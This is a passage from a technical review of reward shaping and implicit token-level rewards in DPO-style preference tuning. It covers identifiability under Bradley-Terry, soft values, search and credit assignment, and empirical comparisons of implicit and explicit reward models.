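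A poor potential can still slow training or misdirect it before it reaches the optimum. In question-answering experiments, Li and colleagues' redistribution outperformed standard reinforcement learning with all the reward at the end. A rival method, which divides the reward among the tokens by attention weights, did worse than standard training. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, rely on the theorem holding even when the potential is inaccurate. They learn a potential for simulated robot tasks from image comparisons made by a small, cheap model, and argue that wrong labels can only reduce the gain in learning speed. They also cap the potential at 0.9, below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so that the final step still earns a positive reward.

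This tolerance also means that the theorem is no evidence for the accuracy of token scores. Random numbers would satisfy it too.

### One ranking, many token rewards

In text, potentials are the only changes to token rewards that leave the ranking margins between complete responses alone. Suppose $r$ and $r'$ are two token-level rewards, and for every complete response to a prompt $x$ the total under $r'$ exceeds the total under $r$ by the same constant $c(x)$. For any partial text $s$, define

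$$\Phi(s)=\sum_{t}\big(r'_t-r_t\big),$$

where the sum runs over the response tokens in $s$. Only one path leads to any text, so this sum has a single value. Adding a token adds one term to it, which gives $r'(s,a)-r(s,a)=\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. At every complete response $\Phi$ equals $c(x)$, so it satisfies the condition on endings. In chess the sum could depend on the order of moves, and $\Phi$ might not exist.

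In the Bradley-Terry model, preferences depend only on differences in total score, so many sets of token rewards fit equally well even with unlimited comparisons of complete responses. For example, if the alphabet has two letters and every response is three letters long, there are 14 token rewards (2 for the first letter, 4 for the second and 8 for the third) but only 8 complete responses. The comparisons determine the totals of those responses up to a constant, which gives 7 independent equations for 14 unknowns.

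*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves a general version for decision problems with discounting. Comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward of every reachable step only up to a potential. If the judge could also compare fragments, including a single step against no step at all, the comparisons would determine the reward of every possible step. Both results assume infinite data and Bradley-Terry noise. With this noise, the size of the difference between two options can be inferred from how often the judge picks each one, whereas the choices of a judge who never errs give only the order. The potential must have the same value at every starting state because the paper's judge can compare trajectories from different starts. In DPO, the two responses in a pair share a prompt, so each prompt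 has its own free constant.

Rafailov and colleagues show that every such family contains a reward that is a log-ratio between some policy and the reference model. The tuned model's probabilities must sum to one at every state, so the average of $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ over the reference model's next tokens must equal 1, and only one member of the family meets this requirement everywhere. DPO can therefore represent any family of dense rewards, meaning rewards that give every token its own number, but only through one member of each family. Rafailov and colleagues conclude, more loosely, that DPO can represent any dense reward.

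So if a judge attached rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 to the two tokens of a response, ideal DPO training would not recover them. It would produce soft advantages, which are the same for every reward function in the family. These don't show which words the judge liked, but that information isn't needed to choose the next token.

### What is special about the exact soft value

The log-ratio of an ideally tuned model is the token's reward shaped by the soft value. Other potentials preserve the best complete behaviour too, but with this one there is no need to look ahead. Write $\ell(s,a)$ for the ideal log-ratio and use it as the reward. The soft value of a state just before the end is then

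$$\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\ell(s,a)/\beta}=\beta\log\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)=0,$$

and working backwards gives zero for every earlier state as well. All future prospects are already in the current scores. If a policy chooses its next-token probabilities to maximize the average of $\ell$ minus β times the KL divergence for that one token, it arrives at $\pi^*$, which is also the optimum for the whole response.

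The result concerns probabilities and does not justify always taking the token with the highest score. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, A has the higher log-ratio at β = 1, but only B can lead to the best response. Finding that response greedily would require using the highest reward reachable from each state as the potential instead.

Rafailov and colleagues use the same cancellation to analyse search. Suppose a search looks $K$ tokens ahead, adds up the rewards and the terms $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and then adds the exact soft value of the state it reaches. The intermediate soft values cancel, leaving β times the log-probability of the $K$ tokens under the ideally tuned model, minus a constant for the starting state. The search therefore looks for the most probable continuation. This equality requires the exact soft value at the last token, because the error in an estimate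 would stay in the sum.

### Where the guarantee ends

Suppose the two tokens of one response have rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, and those of another response to the same prompt have rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. The totals, 1 and 0, rank the responses correctly. But a greedy search picks the first token with reward 0.5 and produces the worse response, and a beam search that keeps only one partial response drops the better one before reaching its second token. With rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 0), which have the same totals, both searches would find the better response. The two sets of rewards differ by a potential, which is −0.8 after the first token of the better response and 0.5 after the first token of the worse one.

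An error of this form cancels out in the total reward for every finished response, but the full error remains when a program scores partial responses to decide which to keep.

A tuned model's log-ratios avoid such errors only if the implicit reward of every complete response is right, including responses that no one ever compared. This is because a prefix score always equals the exponential average of the model's own implicit rewards for the possible continuations. Let β be 1, and suppose the reference model gives the last token of the better response a probability of 0.4 and that of the worse response a probability of 0.5. If the other endings at each point all share one score, the log-ratios in the example require that score to be −1.5 after the first token of the better response and 0.83 after the first token of the worse one. These endings may not have appeared in any preference pair.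 If their true rewards were 1 and 0 respectively, the scores of the first tokens would be misleading, even though the model correctly ranks the pair it was trained on.

Skalse and colleagues propose that such ambiguity is harmless in any application that gives the same result for every reward in the family. The table applies this test to the common uses of token scores, assuming a potential that is zero at the end of every response.

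| Use | Does the potential cancel? | Condition, or what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking complete responses to one prompt by total score | Yes | Every response has reached its end token |
| Exhaustive search over complete responses | Yes | The search drops no partial response because of its score |
| Policy gradient without discounting | Yes, on average | Each token gets credit for all the rewards that follow |
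| Lookahead over a fixed number of tokens | No | The potential of the last state reached |
| Beams of unequal length | No | A different potential for each unfinished response, and none for finished ones |
| Average score per token | Only if lengths are equal | The prompt's constant divided by the length |
| Lowest step score | No | The change in potential at each step |
| Training with discounting | Only with the matching $\gamma$ in the bonus | A reward for delaying a fall in potential |
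| Potential that changes during training | Yes, if each state's potential is the same on entry and exit | The prompt's potential at the time of scoring |

Policy-gradient training raises or lowers the probability of each token in proportion to the sum of the rewards from that token onward. Shaping changes this sum by $-\Phi(s)$, where $s$ is the text before the token. The change is the same for every possible next token, so it doesn't affect the average gradient, though it can change its noise. In the example, the first tokens get credit of 1 and 0 under either set of rewards. If training credited each token only with its own score, the credits would be 0.2 and 0.5, and the model would learn to favor the first token of the worse response.

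Exact soft values would allow a fair comparison between beams of unequal length, because they predict the outcome from any point. If the values have errors, a finished response's score still depends only on its total, but each unfinished response's score includes its own error. The search can then stop too early or too late, depending on the sign of the error.

Averaging log-ratios over tokens can rank a worse response first even when every score is exact. Suppose one response has 3 tokens and a reward of 0.6, and another has 10 tokens and a reward of 1. If the soft value of the prompt is 0, their average log-ratios are 0.2 and 0.1, so the shorter, worse response ranks first. If the soft value is 0.9, their total log-ratios are −0.3 and 0.1 and their averages are −0.1 and 0.01, so the longer response ranks first. The order given by the average therefore depends on how easy the prompt is,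 while the sum ranks the better response first in both cases.

A related error can occur when developers train a separate model to predict values. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict how much text remains. They point out that averaging the loss within each response and then across responses weights each token by one divided by the response's length, which is unknown until the response ends. Suppose half the completions of a prefix are 10 tokens long in total and earn 1, and the other half are 40 tokens long and earn 0. The prefix's value is 0.5, but training with these weights would give 0.8.

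Some methods judge a solution by its lowest-scoring step, which can also go wrong when the scores are exact. Suppose a prompt has a soft value of 0.5. In a correct solution, the value falls to 0.1 and then rises to 1, so the changes are −0.4 and 0.9. In a wrong solution, the value falls to 0.3, then 0.1, then 0, so the lowest change is −0.2. The rule chooses the wrong solution because its lowest change is higher than the correct solution's.

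Discounting is safe if the bonus uses the same $\gamma$ as the return. Log-ratios are undiscounted differences, so combining them with a discounted return violates this condition. Suppose the first token raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.9, but the answer is wrong, so the potential falls to 0 at the end. At $\gamma$ = 0.99, the discounted bonus is 0.4 − 0.81 = −0.41 if the fall comes 10 tokens after the first, but 0.4 − 0.33 = 0.07 if it comes 100 tokens after. Training would then favour wrong answers that look promising for longer. If the bonus also used $\gamma$ = 0.99, its discounted total would be −0.5 in both cases.

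### Potentials that change

In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that a developer can update the potential while the policy learns without changing the optimal policies, if the program records each state's potential on arrival and subtracts that same number on leaving. As before, the sum then reduces to minus the first state's potential at the start of the episode. They demonstrated this with random potentials that never converge.

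If an update comes between entering a state and leaving it, and the program recalculates the state's potential, the old and new values do not cancel. Programs that score a whole response at once with fixed parameters avoid this problem. But the prompt's potential remains in the total and may differ between responses scored at different times, so comparing their totals can rank them wrongly. Müller and Kudenko recalculate all stored rewards after each update.

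Researchers disagree about whether the guarantee holds when the potential changes during training. Müller and Kudenko treat it as settled that a changing potential is safe, while Zhang and colleagues warn that the standard result no longer applies directly if the potential is learned alongside the policy, and recommend freezing it. Devlin and Kudenko's proof is sound on which policies are optimal, but it does not show that a particular learner will find one. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the learner's own current value estimates as the potential and proves convergence in the tabular setting, where the learner stores a separate number for each state, which a language model does not do. Bahrpeyma's review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists as unresolved how the speed of changes in the potential relates to the stability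 of learning. Freezing the potential therefore seems the sensible default.

The potential must also not depend on the action about to be taken. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that researchers proposed a way to convert any reward into a potential over states, actions and times in 2015, and that others showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the optimal policy. The policy can change because a potential that includes actions leaves the term $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$ at the start of the telescoping sum, and this term varies with the first token.

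### A learned advantage used as reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when a learned advantage is used as a reward. They assume that people who compare short clips of behaviour judge the quality of the decisions, not just the reward collected. In their example, the player loses one point per step, and two points in each of two clips. One clip consists of optimal moves, while the other leaves the player four points worse off than optimal play would have. People would probably prefer the optimal clip. An algorithm designed as if people were comparing collected reward will fit a function to their choices and use it as a reward, but the function is actually the advantage of each move under optimal play.

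This mistake is harmless with the exact advantage, because the best move in every state scores 0 and all others score below 0. Taking the best-scoring move is therefore optimal at any discount factor. The advantage is the original reward shaped by the optimal value function, a potential that Ng and colleagues singled out as especially useful.

A learned advantage contains errors, and its highest score in a state may not be 0. Knox and colleagues tested how much this matters in small, randomly generated gridworlds, using artificial preferences based on the quality of decisions. They compared a player that always took the move with the highest learned advantage with one that treated the advantage as a reward and followed the best long-run policy for it. The two players performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 tests, which covered 90 gridworlds, training sets of 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences,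 clips of one or two moves, and noisy or noiseless choices.

Loops explain nearly all of these differences. If any loop of moves has a positive total score, the player that maximizes long-run reward will repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, that player will head for an exit, even in tasks where the best play never ends. Which player does better then depends on whether the task should end. This prediction was right in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both players were close to optimal.

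Shifting the scores so that the best move in every state scored exactly 0 removed the difference in all 90 gridworlds. Knox and colleagues advise against this in practice, because it could change the optimal policy if people were in fact comparing collected reward. As an alternative, they included clips that continue past the end of the task with zero reward, which brought the highest scores closer to 0, but not exactly to 0. Over 100 gridworlds, a standard learning algorithm also learned faster with the learned advantage as its reward than with the true reward, and fastest with the exact advantage.

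They apply their argument to chatbots by treating each complete response as one move in a conversation, and take no position on single tokens. For complete responses to the same prompt, the quality of the decisions differs from the collected reward only by a constant. Their two accounts of human judgement therefore make the same predictions, so DPO data cannot show which is right.

Literal loops cannot occur in text, since every token leads to a new state. But a model can still repeat a phrase, and a token scorer that gave each repetition a small positive score would reward it up to the length limit. Log-ratio scores limit this somewhat. The tuned model's probability cannot exceed 1, so a token's score is at most β log(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability for that token. After a few repetitions, the reference model often assigns the phrase's tokens high probability. If p is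 0.99, a token can score at most about 0.01β.

The bias about when to stop carries over more directly, because the end token is an option at every point. If a separately trained token scorer rates every token 0.01 too high, a 300-token response gains 2 points over a 100-token one. Clips of equal length can't reveal this error, which is why it arose so easily in the gridworlds. DPO, however, compares responses of different lengths, and its log-ratios use next-token probabilities, which must sum to one and so can't all rise together.

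However, log-ratios do not meet the condition that made the exact advantage safe. Wherever the two models differ, at least one next token has a positive score, and if it is not the end token, a program that maximizes the plain sum can raise its score by continuing. A KL penalty with the same β removes this incentive. For any policy $\pi$, the average implicit reward minus the penalty equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Regardless of response length, this is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the policy matches the tuned model. Without the penalty, a policy can score higher than the tuned model by producing more tokens with positive log-ratios, even if they do not improve the response.

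## What preference data determines about single tokens

Comparisons of complete responses cannot determine the reward of a single token, because adding a potential changes no preference. With unlimited data, each token log-ratio still has exactly one optimal value, but many different sets of log-ratios fit equally well on the finite datasets that developers use.

### Unlimited comparisons

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. Judges compare pairs drawn from a sampling distribution $\mu$ that gives every response some probability, and the number of comparisons has no limit. The DPO loss then has exactly one minimum. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$, and $\theta_i$ the implicit reward of response $i$. At the minimum, every response satisfies

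$$\sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)=\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}.$$

The left side is the model's predicted win rate for response $i$ against a random opponent, and the right side is the response's actual win rate. These equations determine all the implicit rewards up to a shared constant, which follows from the probabilities of all responses summing to one.

Once the probability of every complete response is fixed, so is every token log-ratio. This is because a token's probability is the total probability of all responses that begin with the text up to and including that token, divided by the total for all responses that begin with the text before it. The data don't show how judges divided their approval among the words, but the requirement that probabilities sum to one leaves only one member of each family of equivalent token rewards.

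If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimal implicit rewards are the same for every sampling distribution that covers all responses. Otherwise they can depend on how often the judges saw each response. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8. If all three are sampled equally often, their optimal implicit rewards are equal. If B makes up half of the samples and A and C a quarter each, the optimal reward for A is about 0.61 higher than for C, even though judges prefer C to A 80% of the time. This is because A is often compared with B, and judges usually prefer A to B. Developers often use the current model to generate the responses for comparison, so the sampling distribution can change between training rounds.

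The coverage condition is very demanding, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ responses of 20 tokens. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that DPO's guarantees depend on how well the data cover all policies, including bad ones that training might drift towards. Their alternative trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours responses on which the models agree. In the tabular setting, they prove a guarantee that requires the data to cover only one policy.

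### One pair, many allocations

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every response is two tokens long. The reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5, so each of the four responses has a probability of 0.25. The dataset contains a single pair, with AA chosen and BB rejected, and β is 1. The DPO loss depends only on the implicit reward of AA minus that of BB. This difference is 1.386 in all four tuned models below, so they all predict that a judge prefers AA to BB with probability 0.8 and have the same loss, 0.223.

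| Tuned model | Log-ratios in AA | Log-ratios in BB | Probability of AA | BB | AB | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit on the first token | 0.47, 0 | −0.92, 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Credit on the second token | 0, 0.47 | 0, −0.92 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Misleading first token | −0.22, 0.59 | 0.18, −1.20 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Probability moved to unseen responses | 0, −1.83 | 0, −3.22 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

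The models that put all the credit on one token give the same results for the two responses in the dataset, but they differ in which token they credit and which of the two unseen responses they rank higher. In the model with the misleading first token, a beam search that kept only one partial response would keep B and lose the chosen answer.

All four models obey the sum-to-one rule. There are six token scores: two for the first token, two for the second token after A, and two for the second token after B. The rule removes one unknown from each group, which leaves three. Comparing one pair of responses gives only one equation. If judges compared enough pairs to link all four responses, and did so often enough to reveal the exact preference probabilities, there would be three equations and a single solution.

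Some pairs reveal more about individual tokens. If the pair were AA and AB, the score of the shared first token would cancel, and a predicted preference of 0.8 would fix the scores of the second tokens at 0.47 and −0.92. With a larger vocabulary, such a pair would fix only the difference between the two scores, because training could also move probability to or from the other tokens. In most preference pairs, the two responses diverge early and stay different, so the pair constrains only the difference between two long sums of token scores.

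A dataset with one label per pair does not determine even that difference. As *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains, a single recorded choice looks like a preference with probability 1, which the Bradley-Terry model can match only with an infinite gap in reward. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β. A variant called IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared error that sets a finite target, $1/(2\beta)$, for the gap between the two log-probability ratios. This keeps the gap from growing without limit, but the target still applies to the total for each response, so it does not determine how that total is divided among tokens.

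In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze DPO's optima when no response appears in more than one pair and the model can set each response's probability separately. The loss approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every rejected response falls to zero and the probability of every chosen response stays above zero, even if only slightly. Almost all the probability can therefore go to responses outside the preference data. Fisch and colleagues argue that real training is closer to this case than it seems, because datasets usually have only one or a few labels per pair, while models have billions of parameters.

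One proposal is to train the implicit reward to match the differences in score given by an explicit reward model. These targets are finite, and if the pairs cover all possible responses, the result is the optimal policy for that reward model. The reward model can score any number of new pairs without a judge, so expanding coverage takes much less effort, but any error in the reward model carries over to the trained policy.

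In practice, training settles on one allocation, which depends on how the model is trained. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) object in *TIS-DPO* that DPO pushes every token of a chosen response up and every token of a rejected one down with equal weight, although good responses contain poor tokens. Even with equal weight, the tokens can receive unequal scores. In the two-token example, if the model has separate parameters for each point in the text, a small first step of gradient descent gives the first token of AA twice the score of the second. At the first position, raising A and lowering B change the same pair of probabilities, so the two changes reinforce each other. The first token gets more credit because the responses diverge there, although the judge's choice contains no evidence that it was more important.

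Liu and colleagues estimate token weights from the log-ratio between two models, one tuned on the preference data and the other on the same data with the labels swapped. The weights may pick out useful tokens, but the method adds no judgements about individual tokens, so the weights still depend on how the models generalize from labels on whole responses.

A language model shares its parameters across all texts, which narrows the choice considerably. If "thank you" appears in many chosen responses and few rejected ones, the model will probably raise it everywhere. This sharing is why token scores can be informative at all, and also why they can reward superficial patterns. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* describes the scores of single tokens as "weakly identified" and warns that they may reflect formatting that happens to accompany correct answers. (Its remedy is to train the score of every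 prefix directly.)

### Why the level of the scores drifts

Preference data fix differences between responses, but the level of the scores depends on which model wrote the text. Two identities give the size of this effect at any point $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),\qquad
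\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. The average implicit reward per token is −0.022 for tokens sampled from the reference model and 0.019 for tokens sampled from the tuned model. If every position in a 200-token response had these probabilities, the average total reward would be about −4.5 for the reference model's text and 3.9 for the tuned model's. The gap between these totals grows with the length of the text.

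This drift helps explain why the chosen responses often become less likely during DPO training. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both fell while the gap between them grew. Developers often fine-tune the model on the chosen responses before DPO and use the result as the reference model. The chosen responses are then roughly samples from the reference model, so by the first identity their average implicit reward must fall below zero as soon as DPO changes the model. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero and their average showed little trend.

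The likelihood of the chosen answers can therefore fall even as the model improves. For example, if half the chosen answers are excellent and half merely good, a model that moves from an even split to 80% excellent answers has improved, but it has also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen answers. The identity gives only the direction of the change and doesn't show where the lost probability went. It holds for new samples from the reference model, so it applies to a dataset of chosen responses only to the extent that fine-tuning made the reference model match them.

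Fisch and colleagues show how preference training can shift probability towards bad text. They study a bag-of-words model, which gives each word one probability regardless of context. For a pair of equally long responses, they prove that each training step lowers an upper bound on the probability of the chosen response. Probability moves towards text repeating the word that most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

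For example, take a model that ignores context and has a vocabulary of five words, all equally likely at first. The chosen response is "the film was good" and the rejected one is "the film was bad", so training makes "good" more likely and "bad" less likely. With β = 1, by the time the gap in implicit reward between the two responses reaches 4, the probability of the chosen response has fallen from 0.16% to 0.06%, after a brief rise. The probability of "good good good good" has risen from 0.16% to 24%. The word "the" scores −0.74, even though it appears in both responses, because raising the probability of "good" lowered that of every other word. The effect should be weaker in a real language model, which uses context and can learn to raise "good" specifically after "the film was". Still, a harmless word can score below zero merely because training made an alternative more likely.

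Fisch and colleagues propose limiting the downward drift directly by adding a penalty proportional to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ to DPO. By the first identity, this is the same as penalizing a low average implicit reward on the reference model's responses.

### Could the scores be values of correctness?

Every set of prefix scores equals the soft values of some reward, up to a constant for the prompt, because the model's own implicit reward can always serve as that reward. It is harder to tell whether the scores could also be the soft values of the reward a developer cares about, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but three checks can rule this out without labels for single steps.

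If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every soft value does too. A prefix score is the soft value of the partial response minus that of the prompt, $V(x)$, so it must lie between $-V(x)$ and $1-V(x)$. For a given prompt, the scores of all prefixes of all responses must therefore fit in a band of width 1. The average implicit reward of −4.5 in the drift example would be impossible.

At the β of 0.05 that Yuan and colleagues used, the band allows the log-probability ratio of a response to vary by 20, or 0.04 per token in a 500-token solution. If the tuned model made each of those tokens just 5% more probable than the reference model did, the implicit reward would be about 1.2, which is outside the band.

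The usual losses push the scores out of the band. Two responses inside the band differ by at most 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a preference of at most 73%. When the correct answer always wins, as in Yuan and colleagues' pairs, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. Their cross-entropy loss is trained on single solutions labeled right or wrong, and it treats $\sigma$ of the implicit reward as the probability that a solution is correct. Predictions of 95% and 5% require scores of 2.9 and −2.9. So if a model fits either loss well, its scores can't be soft values of a 0-or-1 reward at the stated β.

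Scores that span 6 might still be soft values, with a reward of 6 for correct answers, which is equivalent to a reward of 1 with a smaller β. A stricter check works at any scale, because all correct complete answers to a prompt must have the same implicit reward, and so must all wrong ones. If correct answers differ from each other as much as they differ from wrong ones, the scores measure something besides correctness.

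**Accuracy when the tuned model writes.** An ideally tuned model must answer at least as accurately as its reference model. It maximizes average reward minus a KL penalty for changing the reference model's probabilities. The reference model has no penalty, so the tuned model's average reward must be at least the reference model's average reward plus the tuned model's penalty.

Yuan and colleagues tested their scoring models as problem solvers on 500 competition mathematics problems. They trained each model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems, each with eight solutions labelled by final answer. KTO and NCA are two other preference-tuning losses, of which KTO, like cross-entropy, uses single labelled solutions and NCA, like DPO, uses pairs. The last column gives the average accuracy when the scoring model picks the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-70B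 or the untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Model | Accuracy as a solver | Average accuracy as a scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 45.2% | 45.8% |
| DPO | 25.8% | 50.4% |
| NCA | 35.6% | 49.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 28.6% | 48.4% |
| KTO | 46.6% | 45.7% |

The DPO-tuned model was the best at scoring but the worst at solving problems. The KTO-tuned model was the weakest at scoring and the only one that improved at solving problems, by 7 out of 500. In theory, the gain should be far larger. With β = 0.05, ideal tuning multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Even if the reference model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, the tuned model should solve it 99.8% of the time.

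The guarantee applies to text drawn from the models' unaltered probabilities. Yuan and colleagues do not state how they generated the answers in this test. In their best-of-N experiments they used a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Changing probabilities token by token in this way can in principle break the inequality, but it seems unlikely to explain the result. Where one token leads only to correct answers and another only to wrong ones, an ideal model would favour the wrong token only if the reference model preferred it by more than 485 million to one, so the ideal model would be very accurate at low temperatures too.

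Cohen and colleagues suspected that the missing prompt constant makes these models poor solvers. That may contribute to the cross-entropy result, but DPO did worst even though the constant cancels there.

For unaltered sampling, a short calculation shows what the fall means. Let $w(y)=\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)=e^{\hat r_\theta(y)/\beta}$, and let $c(y)$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of $w$ over the reference model's responses is 1, and the tuned model's accuracy is the average of $w\,c$ over those same responses. For each problem,

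$$\text{accuracy of }\pi_\theta-\text{accuracy of }\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(w(y),\,c(y)\big).$$

Accuracy can therefore fall only if $w$ and correctness have a negative covariance. Yet using the same DPO scores to select among 64 solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its accuracy from 44.6% to 57.0%. Both results can hold if the scores tend to favor correct answers among typical solutions, but some wrong responses that the reference model rarely writes have very large $w$.

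Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of wrong answer once in 10,000 attempts and the tuned model writes it half the time. At β = 0.05, the implicit reward for that answer is about 0.43, probably higher than for any ordinary solution. A set of 64 samples from the reference model contains such an answer less than 1% of the time, so the error rarely affects best-of-64 selection, but it appears in half of the tuned model's answers. It also affects the prefix scores, which average $w$ over all the reference model's continuations, including the rare ones. A prefix can therefore score well because it can lead to an error that never appeared in the training data. Eight typical solutions per problem could hardly have taught the model to avoid such errors.

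If the log-ratio measures soft advantage, the reference model's probability has to stay in it, because the tuned model's log-probability alone also reflects how common a token was before tuning. At β = 0.05, a token with a reference probability of 1% would have its reward lowered by 0.23 just for being rare.

Yuan and colleagues dropped the reference model when scoring, and best-of-N accuracy barely changed. Accuracy fell by about one point for solutions from the weakest generator, Mistral-7B, and rose from 71.2% to 73.6% for the best of 16 solutions from Llama-3.1-70B. When they also left the reference model out of training, accuracy still averaged about 50%. Scoring with the untuned model's log-probabilities gave 45.8%, while picking a solution at random would average 39.1%. The model therefore had more than half of the DPO model's gain over random choice before any tuning on their data.

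One plausible explanation proposed for the imperfect scores is that a good step may be likely under both the tuned and reference models, which lowers its probability ratio, while a bad step may be unlikely under both, which raises it. If the log ratios were exact soft advantages, though, the probability the reference model assigns to a step would add no further information about its value.

They also argue that their theorem still covers the simpler score, because a reference model that gives every token the same probability contributes only a constant. But that constant is added for every token, so it cancels only between texts of equal length. With Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, it is 0.59 per token at β = 0.05, so leaving it out lowers a step's score by 5.9 points relative to a step ten tokens shorter. A uniform reference model would also make the theorem average over continuations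 of random tokens, which have little to do with how any model would finish a solution.

This result is weaker evidence against the soft-value reading than the fall in accuracy is. Yuan and colleagues judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step, which can pick the wrong solution even when the scores are exact, and their reference model had already been preference-tuned. But because plain log-probabilities select solutions about as well, success at best-of-N cannot show that the log-ratios estimate soft values. Comparing possible next tokens at the same point in a text would be a better test, because length would not affect the comparison, and log-probabilities and log-ratios would rank the tokens differently whenever a rare token is the better choice.

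## How the scores hold up on unfamiliar wording and subjects

Most tests of implicit rewards use complete responses. They measure how often the chosen response gets the higher score in preference pairs that the model did not see in training, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The natural comparison is an explicit reward model trained from the same language model on the same pairs. Both fit the Bradley-Terry formula and differ only in how they compute the score.

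*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning pairs, scored models of both types before anyone had studied how they compare. It also revealed a practical weakness of implicit rewards, because a DPO model's accuracy fell to about chance when the testers replaced its reference model with a similar one. However, published models also differ in their training data and recipes, so ranking them cannot isolate the effect of the reward type.

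### The first systematic comparison

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both types themselves, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets: Arena (people's votes between two chatbots), HH-RLHF (people's choices between an assistant's replies) or UltraFeedback (answers to varied prompts, judged by GPT-4). They then tested it on unseen pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three language models.

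| Training collection | Implicit, same collection | Explicit, same collection | Implicit, other collections | Explicit, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

Implicit and explicit models perform about equally on familiar data, with the explicit model scoring higher in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model scores higher in more than 90% of comparisons, by about 3 points on average and 7 at most. Moving to a new dataset has a larger effect than the type of model: it lowers scores by an average of about 13 points for implicit models and about 10 for explicit ones.

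A new dataset changes both the prompts and the style of the answers, so Lin and colleagues also varied them one at a time with Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers, which GPT-4 judged. The implicit reward model did worse than the explicit one in both tests.

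The difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B with DPO, had it write eight answers to each of a new set of prompts, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst answers as a new preference pair. They trained the model on these pairs and repeated the procedure. After the initial DPO training, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark was 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

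After training on Arena, however, the implicit Gemma-2B model scored about one point higher than the explicit one on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another collection of chat answers. It also averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, against 56.3% for the explicit model. With the other two training collections, the explicit model led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

### Does a scorer have to learn to write good answers?

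Some researchers had suspected that implicit models do worse because their task is harder. An explicit model only has to recognize a good answer, while an implicit model can raise an answer's score only by making the answer more probable, so it seemingly must also learn to write good answers. For many problems, writing a correct answer is much harder than checking one.

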